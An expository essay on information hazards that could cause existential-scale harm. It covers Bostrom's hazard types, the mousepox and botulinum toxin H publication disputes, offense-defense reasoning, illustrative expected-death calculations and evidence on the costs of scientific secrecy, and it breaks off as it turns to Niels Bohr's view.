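# Who should decide to withhold information that could cause existential-scale harm

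## What an information hazard is and what it means to withhold one

An information hazard is a risk that comes from true information. Someone who learns the information may be able to do harm with it, or its spread may do harm directly. Common examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and the design of a thermonuclear bomb. Scientists have held back results for this reason since at least the late 1930s. *Loose Talk* (Shapin 2021) recounts how the physicists who discovered that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible tried to keep some of their work secret. The same problem has since arisen in biology, cryptography and AI research. No one has settled when such information should go unpublished, or whether the scientist, the laboratory or journal, or the state should decide.

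The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause it. Because the definition includes potential spread, a result that only one laboratory knows can already pose a hazard. Because it concerns risk, a hazard can exist even if no harm ever follows. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology that later proves safe. The group prefers "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, since otherwise "information hazard" would fit all biological research. It also notes that people often misuse the term by restricting it to information that harms whoever learns it, as a film spoiler does.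 The term also covers information such as a weapon design, which mostly harms people who have never seen it.

Bostrom catalogued information hazards. He did not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. He thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

### Four types of hazard

The catalogue runs to more than thirty types. Many concern small or private harms, but four of them describe how dangerous knowledge travels.

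A *data hazard* is a risk that comes from specific details. In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new form of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, which could have made the toxin easier to acquire (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, 2018).

An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without details, because it gives a capable person enough to start working. Many Allied and German scientists had doubted that anyone could build a nuclear fission weapon, or thought it too costly to attempt in wartime. The destruction of Hiroshima showed every government that the bomb was possible, which Shapin describes as the biggest secret about it.

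A *template hazard* arises when people copy an example. Bostrom had in mind implicit information, such as how a firm organises its work, which a competitor can imitate. The Smyth Report, a history of the Manhattan Project that the US government published within days of Hiroshima, is a larger-scale example. It explained how the project had organised and administered the building of the bomb, as well as much of the basic physics, and Soviet scientists read the Russian translation eagerly.

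An *attention hazard* arises when pointing out something dangerous, even something already public, helps a would-be attacker choose among many options. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that the group had noticed biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna of the Combating Terrorism Center's publication, quotes the message. It adds that George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, so the warnings may not have been the only cause.

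### Neighbouring ideas

The definition excludes false information. A false claim that a poisonous drug is safe can kill people, but others can publish a correction. Dangerous information that is true can't be corrected, so the remaining options are to limit its spread or to prepare for its use.

Trade secrets and embarrassing facts are harder to separate, because Bostrom's scheme includes both, as "intellectual property hazards" and "embarrassment hazards". They differ from a weapon design in who bears the loss. A firm loses money if a rival copies its process, and the people involved in a scandal lose face if it comes out, but strangers may well gain in both cases. However, a company laboratory can hold commercial and dangerous secrets in the same file, and can use the dangerous ones to excuse its silence about the commercial ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie,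 2026) proposes that anyone who invokes an information hazard should write down who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale, which would be difficult for a firm that is only protecting its market position.

Classification is a legal status that a government confers, and it corresponds only loosely to how dangerous the information is. According to Shapin, US officials made 53,425 new classification decisions in 2015 and classified another 52.8 million documents because they contained material that was already secret. Probably very little of this material could help anyone cause a catastrophe. Meanwhile, the genomes of several extremely dangerous viruses were in the public domain when Bostrom wrote. The botulinum researchers withheld their sequence on their own initiative.

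### Harm on an existential scale

Existential-scale harm means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This wording follows definitions by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, both of which appear in the online essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed at least 50 million people but does not meet this definition, because humanity recovered.

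It is not entirely clear what counts as an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks whether to judge such an event by what finally happens or by how far humanity's prospects fall at the time, and whether to measure that fall in potential or in expected value. The choice matters for information because publishing a workable method of causing human extinction would lower humanity's prospects immediately, even if nobody ever used it.

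Hardly any single fact could cause existential-scale harm. Large-scale harm takes materials, skill, money and organisation as well as knowledge, and the knowledge usually comes in parts. Lewis and colleagues compare these parts to the pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous while many others are missing, and the most hazardous piece is the one that is hardest to find, whether it is an experimental result or an unwritten laboratory skill. Al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme shows how little an idea can achieve by itself. The group started with books, journal articles and a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The first specialist it hired failed to obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money, and the group had to abandon its laboratory after the US-led intervention in Afghanistan in 2001.

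The other pieces also determine how bad the worst case can be. Even with the sequence of the botulinum toxin, an attacker would find it very difficult to spread the toxin widely enough for mass casualties, so Lewis and colleagues put the worst case at a new weapon of terror. They contrast this with a 2001 paper by Australian researchers who, while looking for a way to control mice, modified the mousepox virus and found that the new strain killed vaccinated animals. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and the worst case there was a smallpox virus that could escape the vaccine, which Lewis and colleagues considered a threat to human civilisation. Such a virus might still not cause extinction, and to make it an attacker would need smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, as well as the paper's findings.

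Information can become more dangerous as the other things needed to misuse it get easier to obtain. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that large language models can bring people with little training in biology up to expert level or beyond. The tasks were done on a computer, so the finding concerns knowledge and planning more than laboratory skill. Still, expertise used to be scarce, and a result that was safe to publish when few people could use it may not stay safe. The research team described its finding as an attention hazard and published it without operational detail, arguing that concealment would hold back the training and access controls needed in response.

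### The choices open to a holder

Withholding means any choice not to make information fully public, and it can begin before there is anything to hide. Bostrom noted that one can simply invest less in finding certain things out. In order of time, the choices are these:

| Choice | Who then knows | Can the holder go back on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not doing the research | Nobody, unless someone else does it | Yes, by doing it later |
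| Not writing it up | The people in the laboratory | Yes, while notes and memories last |
| Telling a few people | Those people and anyone they tell | Not for the people told |
| Delaying publication | The holders now, the public later | Yes, until the release |
| Redacting | The public, apart from the missing part | The missing part can follow; the rest cannot come back |
| Restricting access | Vetted users under conditions, an arrangement called managed access | Only in part: the holder can end access, but users keep what they have learned |
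| Publishing | Anyone | No |

A holder can easily move down the table, toward openness, but can almost never move back up. *Information hazards why you should care and what you can do*, another essay from Convergence Analysis, observes that a holder who starts cautiously can often become more open later. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2018) warned that one well-meaning scientist is enough to let a technological hazard out "irretrievably". The Smyth Report is an early example. Its first printing, about a thousand copies in August 1945, mentioned an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford. The September edition omitted the sentence, but in 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found it, word for word, in the Russian translation.

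Even if the holders of information later release it, the time lost to secrecy can't be recovered. While the toxin sequence was restricted, fewer groups could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories eventually received the organism and tested it, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. By then, researchers had misjudged the danger for months.

A public dispute over whether to publish a finished paper reveals to hostile readers which results experts fear, so Lewis and colleagues advise deciding before the experiment where possible. Researchers also have more options at that stage. Esvelt gives the example of a team that assembled horsepox, another relative of smallpox, in the laboratory. If other experts had known of the plan, they could have suggested demonstrating the technique on a virus of similar size with no especially deadly relative. The *International AI Safety Report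 2026* (2026) describes a comparable substitution, in which researchers test AI systems on harmless procedures similar to weapons work to learn how much the systems would help with it.

Navaie proposes a four-level disclosure ladder for finished work: public, redacted, controlled access and delayed. Under this proposal, whoever restricts an artefact must publicly record that a restriction exists and set a date or condition for reviewing it, so that outsiders can object. This makes withholding accountable, but the record risks attracting the wrong readers. Bostrom pointed out that an adversary who learns that someone is concealing an idea may infer that it is valuable.

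### Three levels of decision

Who decides whether to withhold information depends on how far it has spread. In a hypothetical case, a virologist named Lind is testing a cattle vaccine, and one of her altered strains unexpectedly infects the vaccinated animals. A related virus infects people. Only Lind and her doctoral student know about the result.

For now, the decision is up to an individual. Lind faces the dual-use problem, as the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) calls it in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. The knowledge could be used for good or bad ends, and the risk of bad use is high enough that it is unclear whether she may go on. She could destroy the samples and say nothing, or warn the vaccine's makers, who would want to know. She understands the experiment better than anyone, but a surprising paper would help her career, and she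 cannot tell whether another laboratory is a month away from rediscovering the result. Her student could also reveal it. When several people know a secret, any one of them can release it, so the person most willing to do so tends to prevail. This tendency is called the unilateralist's curse.

Lind reports the result to her university's biosafety committee and later sends a manuscript to a journal, which brings institutions into the decision. The committee can halt the work, her funder can attach conditions to further money, and the journal can ask security experts to examine the paper. In the United States, the official definition of "dual-use research of concern" depends on whether one can reasonably anticipate that others could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* acknowledges that this is hard to know without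 insight into the minds of the people who would misuse them. Each institution also controls only its own decisions, so if the journal refuses the paper, Lind can send it to another or post it online herself.

The committee alerts the health ministry, and the decision becomes one for society. A government can classify the result, control its export or seek a prior restraint, a legal order that forbids publication in advance. It may also know of hostile weapons programmes unknown to Lind. But its orders do not bind laboratories abroad. The people with most at stake, from the farmers who rely on the vaccine to everyone the human virus could infect, have also had no say, and officials cannot put the details to a public debate without publishing them. The mousepox result also reached government officials, in Australia, who judged it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise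 repeat the experiment with a contagious virus and not foresee the outcome.

Whether to withhold Lind's result depends on whether silence would make a catastrophe less likely and how much it would harm the people who need a better vaccine. Who is entitled to decide is a separate question, because Lind might judge the danger correctly and still have no right to choose for everyone exposed to it. A ministry with full legal authority might also misjudge the danger.

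## How to judge whether withholding would reduce the danger

Withholding a result makes people safer only if it stops someone who would otherwise have used it to do harm, and only if defenders lose less from its absence than attackers do. Besides the result itself, a judge has to know what is already in print, who might misuse the result, what else they would need, and how soon they would find it themselves. For this reason, Lewis and colleagues reject the usual scale from openness to secrecy. They point out that the same biological fact can be dangerous if a hostile state knows it but harmless if a lone terrorist does. They suggest several tests to use instead of the scale.

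### What the information adds, and for whom

The first test is how much capacity for harm the information adds to what is already widely available. A paper on a terrifying disease may add almost nothing. Knowing how a common medicine works may add a good deal, because it can help someone alter a germ to resist the drug. Official lists of dangerous work are therefore only a rough guide. The US policy that Lewis and colleagues examined covered seven kinds of experiment on certain listed organisms, and they could easily imagine hazardous research outside it.

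They then consider whether the information is the hardest to obtain of the things an attacker still lacks. An attacker short of money or skilled staff gains most from a result that makes the money or staff unnecessary, so a cheaper way of doing something familiar can be more hazardous than a new discovery. The other things an attacker needs tend to get easier to obtain, so a holder should also judge the hazard that a result is likely to pose in future.

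The skill of the likely misusers affects both what they can do with the information and what they can discover without help. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. If a fact is easy to discover and the only plausible misusers are a few sophisticated groups, Lewis and colleagues think the holder can share it widely, because those groups probably have it already or soon will, and defenders may benefit. Publicising the same fact is risky if the plausible misusers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have discovered it alone. A scientist's claim that any competent colleague could have worked something out is therefore reassuring only if the likely misusers are as competent as that colleague.

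### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

The last test, whether disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, is the hardest to apply. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyzes it in detail. The paper examines whether AI researchers could safely adopt the publication habits of computer security, where people who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and then make it public.

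Publication does not help attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway or who cannot understand and apply it. It most helps those who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, the zone includes even very capable attackers. If the publication includes a finished program that takes no skill to use, the zone extends down to beginners. Different parts of one publication can also have different zones. In an AI paper, the idea mainly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves, the code helps less able users, and the trained model helps people who could not afford to train their own. The holder of a result therefore has reason to judge its parts separately.

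Publication helps defenders if it alerts them to a weakness or gives them something to build a defence with. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden flaws, and of little use when everyone already knows the one obvious way to misuse it. Even then, it helps only if more people start work on a defence, a defence is possible, and people can put it in place without too much expense or disruption.

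Nearly all these factors favour publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it often reaches users automatically over the internet. Attackers are also quite likely to find the flaw themselves, so withholding it prevents less harm. In biology, by contrast, some viruses are extremely hard to vaccinate against (researchers had no HIV vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote), and publishing how to make such a virus would warn people of a danger they could not remove. Even a successful vaccine has to go through trials and then reach millions of people one at a time. But if doctors could have an effective treatment reasonably soon, publication may be the better choice in biology too.

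Their clearest example of knowledge that favours attack is uranium enrichment. If scientists had published the methods in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have been better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. Door locks are a less deadly example. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

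Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expected publication to make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone relied on people recognising each other by voice, a habit no one can patch. Programs that detect AI output are only a partial answer, since an attacker who has the detector can use it to pick out the fakes it misses.

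The analysis covers only security, and it notes that a decision should also weigh the general benefits of openness. It deliberately excludes scientists' common argument that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasoned this way, all of them would publish and each could blame the others. It advises researchers to consider instead what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This is sensible advice for people setting a rule for a field, but it is less convincing for a single laboratory with no influence over its rivals. That laboratory cannot stop others from rediscovering the result, and its silence gains time only until they do.

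### An illustrative example

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of that time. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to make a virus more dangerous. Publication would add a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that someone causes an event killing 100 million people, which falls short of existential-scale harm. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, an average over a very large chance that nobody dies and a very small chance that 100 million people do. The risk lasts until a countermeasure exists. If the laboratory publishes, scientists everywhere start work and have a countermeasure in two years, so publication adds 2,000 expected deaths.

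Now suppose the laboratory says nothing and makes no preparations, and another laboratory finds and publishes the result at the end of year three. Work on the countermeasure starts only then and again takes two years. The world goes through the same two dangerous years, with the same 2,000 expected deaths, only later. The delay might still help if medicine improved enough in the meantime to shorten that work. But if misuse became easy enough to double the yearly risk, expected deaths would rise to 4,000.

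If the laboratory shares the result with a trusted group that finishes the countermeasure before the rediscovery, no one faces the danger unprotected, and the laboratory avoids all 2,000 expected deaths. If the group takes four years, the world is exposed for one year, with 1,000 expected deaths.

All this assumes that no attacker finds the result before the public does. The last column of the table shows the expected deaths if one attacker finds it in secret at the end of year one and is as dangerous as all the attackers whom publication would have helped.

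| Choice | No attacker finds it early | An attacker finds it after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Withhold and make no preparations | 2,000, but later | 4,000 |
| Withhold; trusted group needs two years | 0 | 1,000 |
| Withhold; trusted group needs three years | 0 | 2,000 |
| Withhold; trusted group needs four years | 1,000 | 3,000 |

If an attacker is working in secret, silence without preparation is the worst choice, because it gives the attacker two extra years in which nobody is building a defence. Telling a trusted group is better than open publication only if the group finishes a defence within three years.

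The holder seldom knows whether such an attacker exists. If the chance is one in ten, withholding while a trusted group prepares for three years results in 200 expected deaths, compared with 2,000 for publishing and 2,200 for withholding without preparation. On these numbers, withholding reduces expected deaths only if someone uses the time to prepare.

The example also assumes that the trusted group keeps the secret, and it leaves out any other good the paper might do. If the same result would speed up a treatment that saves 700 people a year from an ordinary disease, withholding it for three years would lead to 2,100 deaths and cancel the gain.

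### The mousepox paper

The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* describes how Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, the Australian researchers who altered the mousepox virus, took advice before they published. A biosafety committee and a government advisory committee had approved the experiment. The researchers' proposal mentioned that the altered virus might kill the mice, though they thought this unlikely. According to Jackson, neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment. After seeing the result, the researchers consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress it. The head of their research organisation then asked the Australian government, which found no breach of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and did not object.

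The treaty bans work on biological agents only if it has no peaceful or defensive justification. Controlling mice is a peaceful purpose, so the experiment could comply with the treaty and still produce something useful to an attacker. To judge whether the results would help an attacker, the government would have had to consider questions like those Lewis and colleagues later set out.

The evidence is mixed on what the paper added. Jackson said that four earlier papers had reported greater lethality after a similar change to a related virus. The new and alarming finding was that the altered mousepox killed vaccinated animals. Another Australian group argued that even this result was predictable and that the researchers should not have attempted the work. If that group was right, specialists could have reached the conclusion themselves, and the paper would have been most useful to people with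 less expertise.

In 2001, however, such people could have done little with it. An attacker needed smallpox to use the finding against humans, and no one had yet assembled a virus of that family from its sequence. The plausible misusers were therefore a few state programmes, which probably understood the general idea already. Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said in response to the paper that one engineered germ or another could overcome any vaccine. His response suggests that the Soviet programme was familiar with the principle, though it doesn't prove that the programme knew of this particular change.

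Some experts thought that the paper helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough, and it prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Publication in 2001 looks defensible given who could have misused the paper at the time. Lewis and colleagues are warier. They think that the reasons for disclosure may need to be stronger because the worst case was so grave and because they consider the finding a large part of what an attacker would need to know. Publishing the same paper would also be harder to defend now that a team has assembled horsepox in the laboratory, because an attacker may no longer need to obtain a stock of smallpox.

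Much of the attention the result received came from press coverage rather than the paper itself. Ramshaw mentioned it to *New Scientist* in an interview about something else, and the magazine prepared an article to coincide with publication. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Jackson thought the article sensationalised the work. The coverage revived after the anthrax letters of October 2001. A spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, said that warning scientists about the potential of their discoveries inevitably risked alerting "the unscrupulous" as well. A holder who considers only a manuscript's wording will miss the danger that publicity adds.

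No one has since used an altered smallpox virus in an attack, but this is only weak evidence that publication was right, because the chance of an attack was always small. Cases of successful withholding are also hard to find for comparison. Stories circulated of researchers who destroyed their virus stocks after an alarming result and published nothing, but if they kept quiet, nobody can study the effect.

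### Botulinum toxin H

Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health made the opposite choice in 2013. They had found what they called toxin H, a botulinum toxin, in a sample from a sick baby, and they withheld its sequence. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues wrote in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2013) that they knew of no earlier security redaction in life-science publishing. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom the journal consulted, called the redaction "responsible and prudent" in a report carried by WKNO FM (2013).

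The decision's weakness was its effect on defenders. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, first asked Arnon for the bacterial strain in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014. Officials wanted to use it to test whether the antitoxins in the national stockpile worked. They had not asked him to keep the sequence secret. By September 2012, a senior official at the National Institutes of Health was so frustrated that he told Arnon in writing he was ready to "declare defeat". Arnon feared that the sequence would reach foreign weapons makers or hackers, and his team kept it off computer hard drives.

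Other laboratories were also unable to work on the toxin. Andreas Rummel, a researcher in Hannover, told NPR that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. He doubted that the sequence posed any threat, because the bare toxin would lack the proteins that normally stabilise it. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin said that without the strain or the sequence, nobody could check whether the toxin was new.

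Branswell, a health reporter, wrote that the journal would add the sequence to the record once someone had developed an antitoxin. That condition was partly circular, since few people could work on an antitoxin without the sequence or the strain. One of the paper's referees had agreed that the risk of misuse outweighed the case for immediate release, but wanted the authors instead to wait a year or two, until countermeasures existed, and then publish everything together.

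In 2015, CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that tests by the CDC and the University of Wisconsin had shown that an existing antitoxin worked. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the Californian team had tested an older, weaker product. Government scientists had already published the sequence in December 2014, after hearing of her group's early results. Those early results came within a year of the CDC receiving the strain, so if Arnon had sent it in 2011, the CDC might well have corrected the error before the 2013 papers appeared.

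The fear of resistance had some basis, however, because existing antitoxins work against this toxin but less well than against familiar ones. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019), in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, reported that neutralising it took 500 times as much standard antitoxin as neutralising an ordinary type A toxin. They calculated that a single vial might be inadequate for some patients. Arnon was on the team, so it had an interest in the answer, but *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review of the field, also describes neutralisation as 20 to more than 500 times less efficient, depending on the antitoxin.

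Paul Keim, a former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, thought that the journal had been right to remove the sequence from the public version. But he complained, in a commentary quoted by CIDRAP, that researchers who needed the sequence could have received it under a confidentiality agreement, with a fixed date for its eventual release. This criticism holds without hindsight, because defenders needed the strain to find out whether the toxin resisted every antitoxin, and if it did, they urgently needed both the strain and the sequence to make a new one. Arnon therefore had good reason to share both with defenders in 2011, whatever he decided about the public. Lewis and colleagues likewise conclude that the balance may have favoured at least limited disclosure.

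### The argument from extreme stakes

When the worst case is human extinction, a holder may feel that this kind of weighing is out of place. Nobody can undo a publication. When the size of a danger is uncertain, it is better to be too careful than too careless. Extinction would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the ordinary benefits of a paper. It seems to follow that the holder should keep silent.

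The premise about irreversibility is mostly true, but the value of waiting depends on what the holder learns in the meantime. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the result in the numerical example is dangerous, and a year of tests would settle the question. Waiting could then avoid up to 200 expected deaths, and is worthwhile if the delay would cause fewer deaths than that. If nobody runs the tests, the holder will know no more after a year than before. Withholding can also cause irreversible harm, such as deaths in an epidemic that a countermeasure would have stopped.

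Lewis and colleagues accept that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it. If the estimate of 1 in 100,000 is equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low, the average of the three possible figures is about 3.7 in 100,000. That raises the expected deaths from 1,000 a year to 3,700. The average is higher than the original estimate because the possible underestimate affects it much more than the possible overestimate does.

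The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If nobody knows how many lives a warning might save, the possibility that it would save a great many raises its average value. Shevlane and Dafoe make the related point that a larger potential harm amplifies the security effects of disclosure, whether good or bad. Uncertainty is therefore a reason for silence only when the possible harms of publishing are more extreme than the possible benefits. It is always a reason to find out more, and Lewis and colleagues add that anything that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable.

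The premise about tiny probabilities depends heavily on whether future people count. Extinction would kill about eight billion living people, so an added one-in-a-billion chance of it amounts to eight expected deaths, and many medical papers do more good than that. But if extinction also prevented a hundred trillion future people from living, the same chance would amount to 100,000 expected lives lost, and hardly any single paper could make up for that. One can reject the premise by denying either that the absence of future people is a loss of this kind or that multiplying values by probabilities is a good guide when the probabilities are so small.

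Anyone who accepts the premise seems committed to almost unlimited secrecy. No one can prove that a paper on soil bacteria has less than one chance in a billion of contributing to extinction, and an official or company with something to hide could always claim that disclosure carries at least that much risk. Philosophers call a way of deciding "fanatical" if even a remote possibility of a large enough outcome can override everything else.

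Defenders of the argument can reply that secrecy also carries some tiny chance of extinction, since the paper on soil bacteria might lead to the drug that stops a future plague. In the dispute over H5N1 bird flu, Lewis and colleagues even treat nature as one of the "bad actors", because withholding information about dangerous mutations would have made natural strains harder to monitor. Without a specific reason to think that publication raises the risk more than it lowers it, the two estimated risks roughly cancel, and the decision can rest on the ordinary benefits. But with a hundred trillion lives at stake, even a remaining difference of one in a trillion is worth a hundred lives in expectation, and no one can estimate probabilities that finely.

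A more practical reply draws on Navaie's proposal that other people should disregard the danger unless the holder can write down who would misuse the information and how. This rules out the soil bacteria example, but it can also overlook small risks that add up. A thousand papers that each add one chance in a billion together add about one in a million. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a rule for the whole field helps here, because whoever chooses the rule has to count both the combined risk of all thousand papers and the combined loss from suppressing them.

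Even a clear danger is a reason to keep information from attackers, not from everyone. If a few vetted laboratories can build a defence with little risk of a leak, high stakes are a reason to tell them quickly.

The argument hardly applies to toxin H, where the worst case was far from extinction. It has some force against the mousepox paper. But if a smallpox virus could escape the vaccine, defenders needed to learn this while they still had time to develop drugs.

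## The case for openness and what secrecy costs

Many scientists presume that researchers should publish their results unless someone gives a good enough reason to withhold them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the secret laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, said that secrecy strikes at "the very root of what science is" (quoted in Satyanarayana 2011, *Dual dual-use research of concern*). People give four arguments for this presumption: openness speeds up research, lets others correct mistakes, helps people defend against threats, and respects the freedom to inquire and speak. A single irreversible misuse would weaken some of these arguments much more than others.

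### Faster progress

The argument from progress rests on three assumptions: researchers build on earlier results, nobody can tell in advance who will make the best use of a new one, and the growth of knowledge does more good than harm overall. If these hold, withholding a result does more harm than its author can see, because the author does not know what others would have done with it. Economists have measured part of that harm in two periods when the flow of knowledge suddenly stopped.

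*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines how the First World War cut scientists off from research abroad. After war broke out in 1914, foreign journals arrived very late, and scientists in the Allied countries lost touch with those in Germany and its allies. The separation outlasted the war because Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. The share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to citations of work from home. Citations to enemy papers from before the war did not drop in this way, which suggests that scientists had not seen the newer work, rather than that they refused to credit it.

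The economists then followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and compared fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that had not. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the future enemy countries, mostly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 33% relative to the biologists'. In a field as dependent on foreign work as American biochemistry, a scientist's chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination was about one in a thousand each year before the war, and the estimated fall was as large as that chance.

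War disrupts science in other ways, but the estimates held up when the economists allowed for separate yearly changes in each field on each side, and when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. They also found that losing access to the most-cited 1% of research did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%. A result that experts consider dangerous may also be an important one, and withholding it could then do more damage than withholding an ordinary paper.

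Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, examined a case closer to deliberate withholding. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. It issued about 11,200 orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one in 25 applications, for inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. Inventors could not appeal, and after 1941 they risked two years in prison for disobeying. The office lifted nearly all the orders together on 30 November 1945.

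Officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and ordinary patents would be misleading. Gross instead compared secret patents filed in different years. The secrecy orders ended together, so an invention filed in 1940 typically stayed secret much longer than one filed in 1945. Among inventions without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to attract later citations than those filed in 1940, after adjustment for citations to ordinary patents of the same type and year. The gap appeared in inventions that followed within three or four years and then faded. Secrecy seems to have deprived these technologies of a generation of follow-on work, but other inventors eventually took up the original ideas.

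The orders also changed what firms worked on. Gross estimates that, after accounting for pre-war records, a firm whose wartime applications in a technology area all became secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that area in the late 1940s than a firm with hardly any secret applications. For firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the gap was 67 points. Some of these firms may have switched to trade secrets rather than invented less. Products stayed off the market too. The 1944 and 1946 catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, contained almost none of the new chemical terms found in secret patents, but about a tenth of those from ordinary patents. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

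Government contractors had no detectable loss of later citations. They could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. This may not explain the whole difference, because they also had a guaranteed customer, but the result fits the view that secrecy does less harm when people who need the information can get it.

Gross also found that the policy probably worked. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and in other patents only from 1945, when the orders began to end. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of public view, though it would not reveal a leak to a foreign spy, who would have had no reason to publish.

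Neither study provides much evidence about the rare result that might contribute to an existential catastrophe. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which the government kept secret after 1945, so his figures exclude the most dangerous inventions of the period. He also could not establish the effect on invention as a whole, because the technologies with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war. The First World War cut scientists off from whole foreign literatures, whereas a journal that redacts a genetic sequence removes only part of one paper. Most importantly, nobody can count the disasters that secrecy prevented. If withholding a result removes a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the chance that it prevents one within five years is only about 1 in 20,000.

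These findings support openness as a general policy, but they are a weak reason to publish a particular result that someone could use to cause extinction. Inventors recovered much of the lost progress within a few years of 1945. Some harms of secrecy are also irreversible, but extinction would end scientific progress altogether. The argument from progress remains strong for such a result only when people need it to prevent another catastrophe.

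### Correcting mistakes

Publishing a result lets other people find mistakes that its authors missed. In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton listed both the common ownership of findings and "organized skepticism" among the norms of science. The second depends on the first, because skeptics cannot test a finding that its owner keeps private.

John Stuart Mill made the general case for openness in *On Liberty* (1859), giving four reasons for letting people express unpopular opinions. The opinion may be true, however certain its opponents feel. If it is false, it may still contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even a wholly true belief becomes a prejudice if nobody challenges it, and people may eventually forget what it means.

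Mill's reasons do not transfer easily to information hazards. People usually want to silence an opinion because they think it false or wicked, but a scientist who withholds the sequence of a virus does so because it is accurate. Debate would not make the sequence less useful to an attacker. Mill's point about fallibility applies much better to the judgement that the sequence is dangerous. He observed that the usefulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion and needs discussion as much as the opinion does. The same applies to its harmfulness. The researchers who withheld the toxin H sequence overestimated the danger, and their secrecy made the mistake harder for others to find.

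When a misuse could be irreversible, correcting mistakes afterward is worth little, because people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. If the mistake was to publish, critics cannot undo it by pointing it out. But finding mistakes requires only enough competent critics who are independent of the author, not the whole public. There is therefore still a strong reason to show a dangerous result, and the case for hiding it, to some people outside the laboratory.

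### Defence and Bohr's open world

As Shevlane and Dafoe showed, the argument from defence holds only where people can fix a weakness before attackers exploit it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who joined the Allied atomic bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, thought about defence differently, because he believed secrecy between states was itself a cause of danger.

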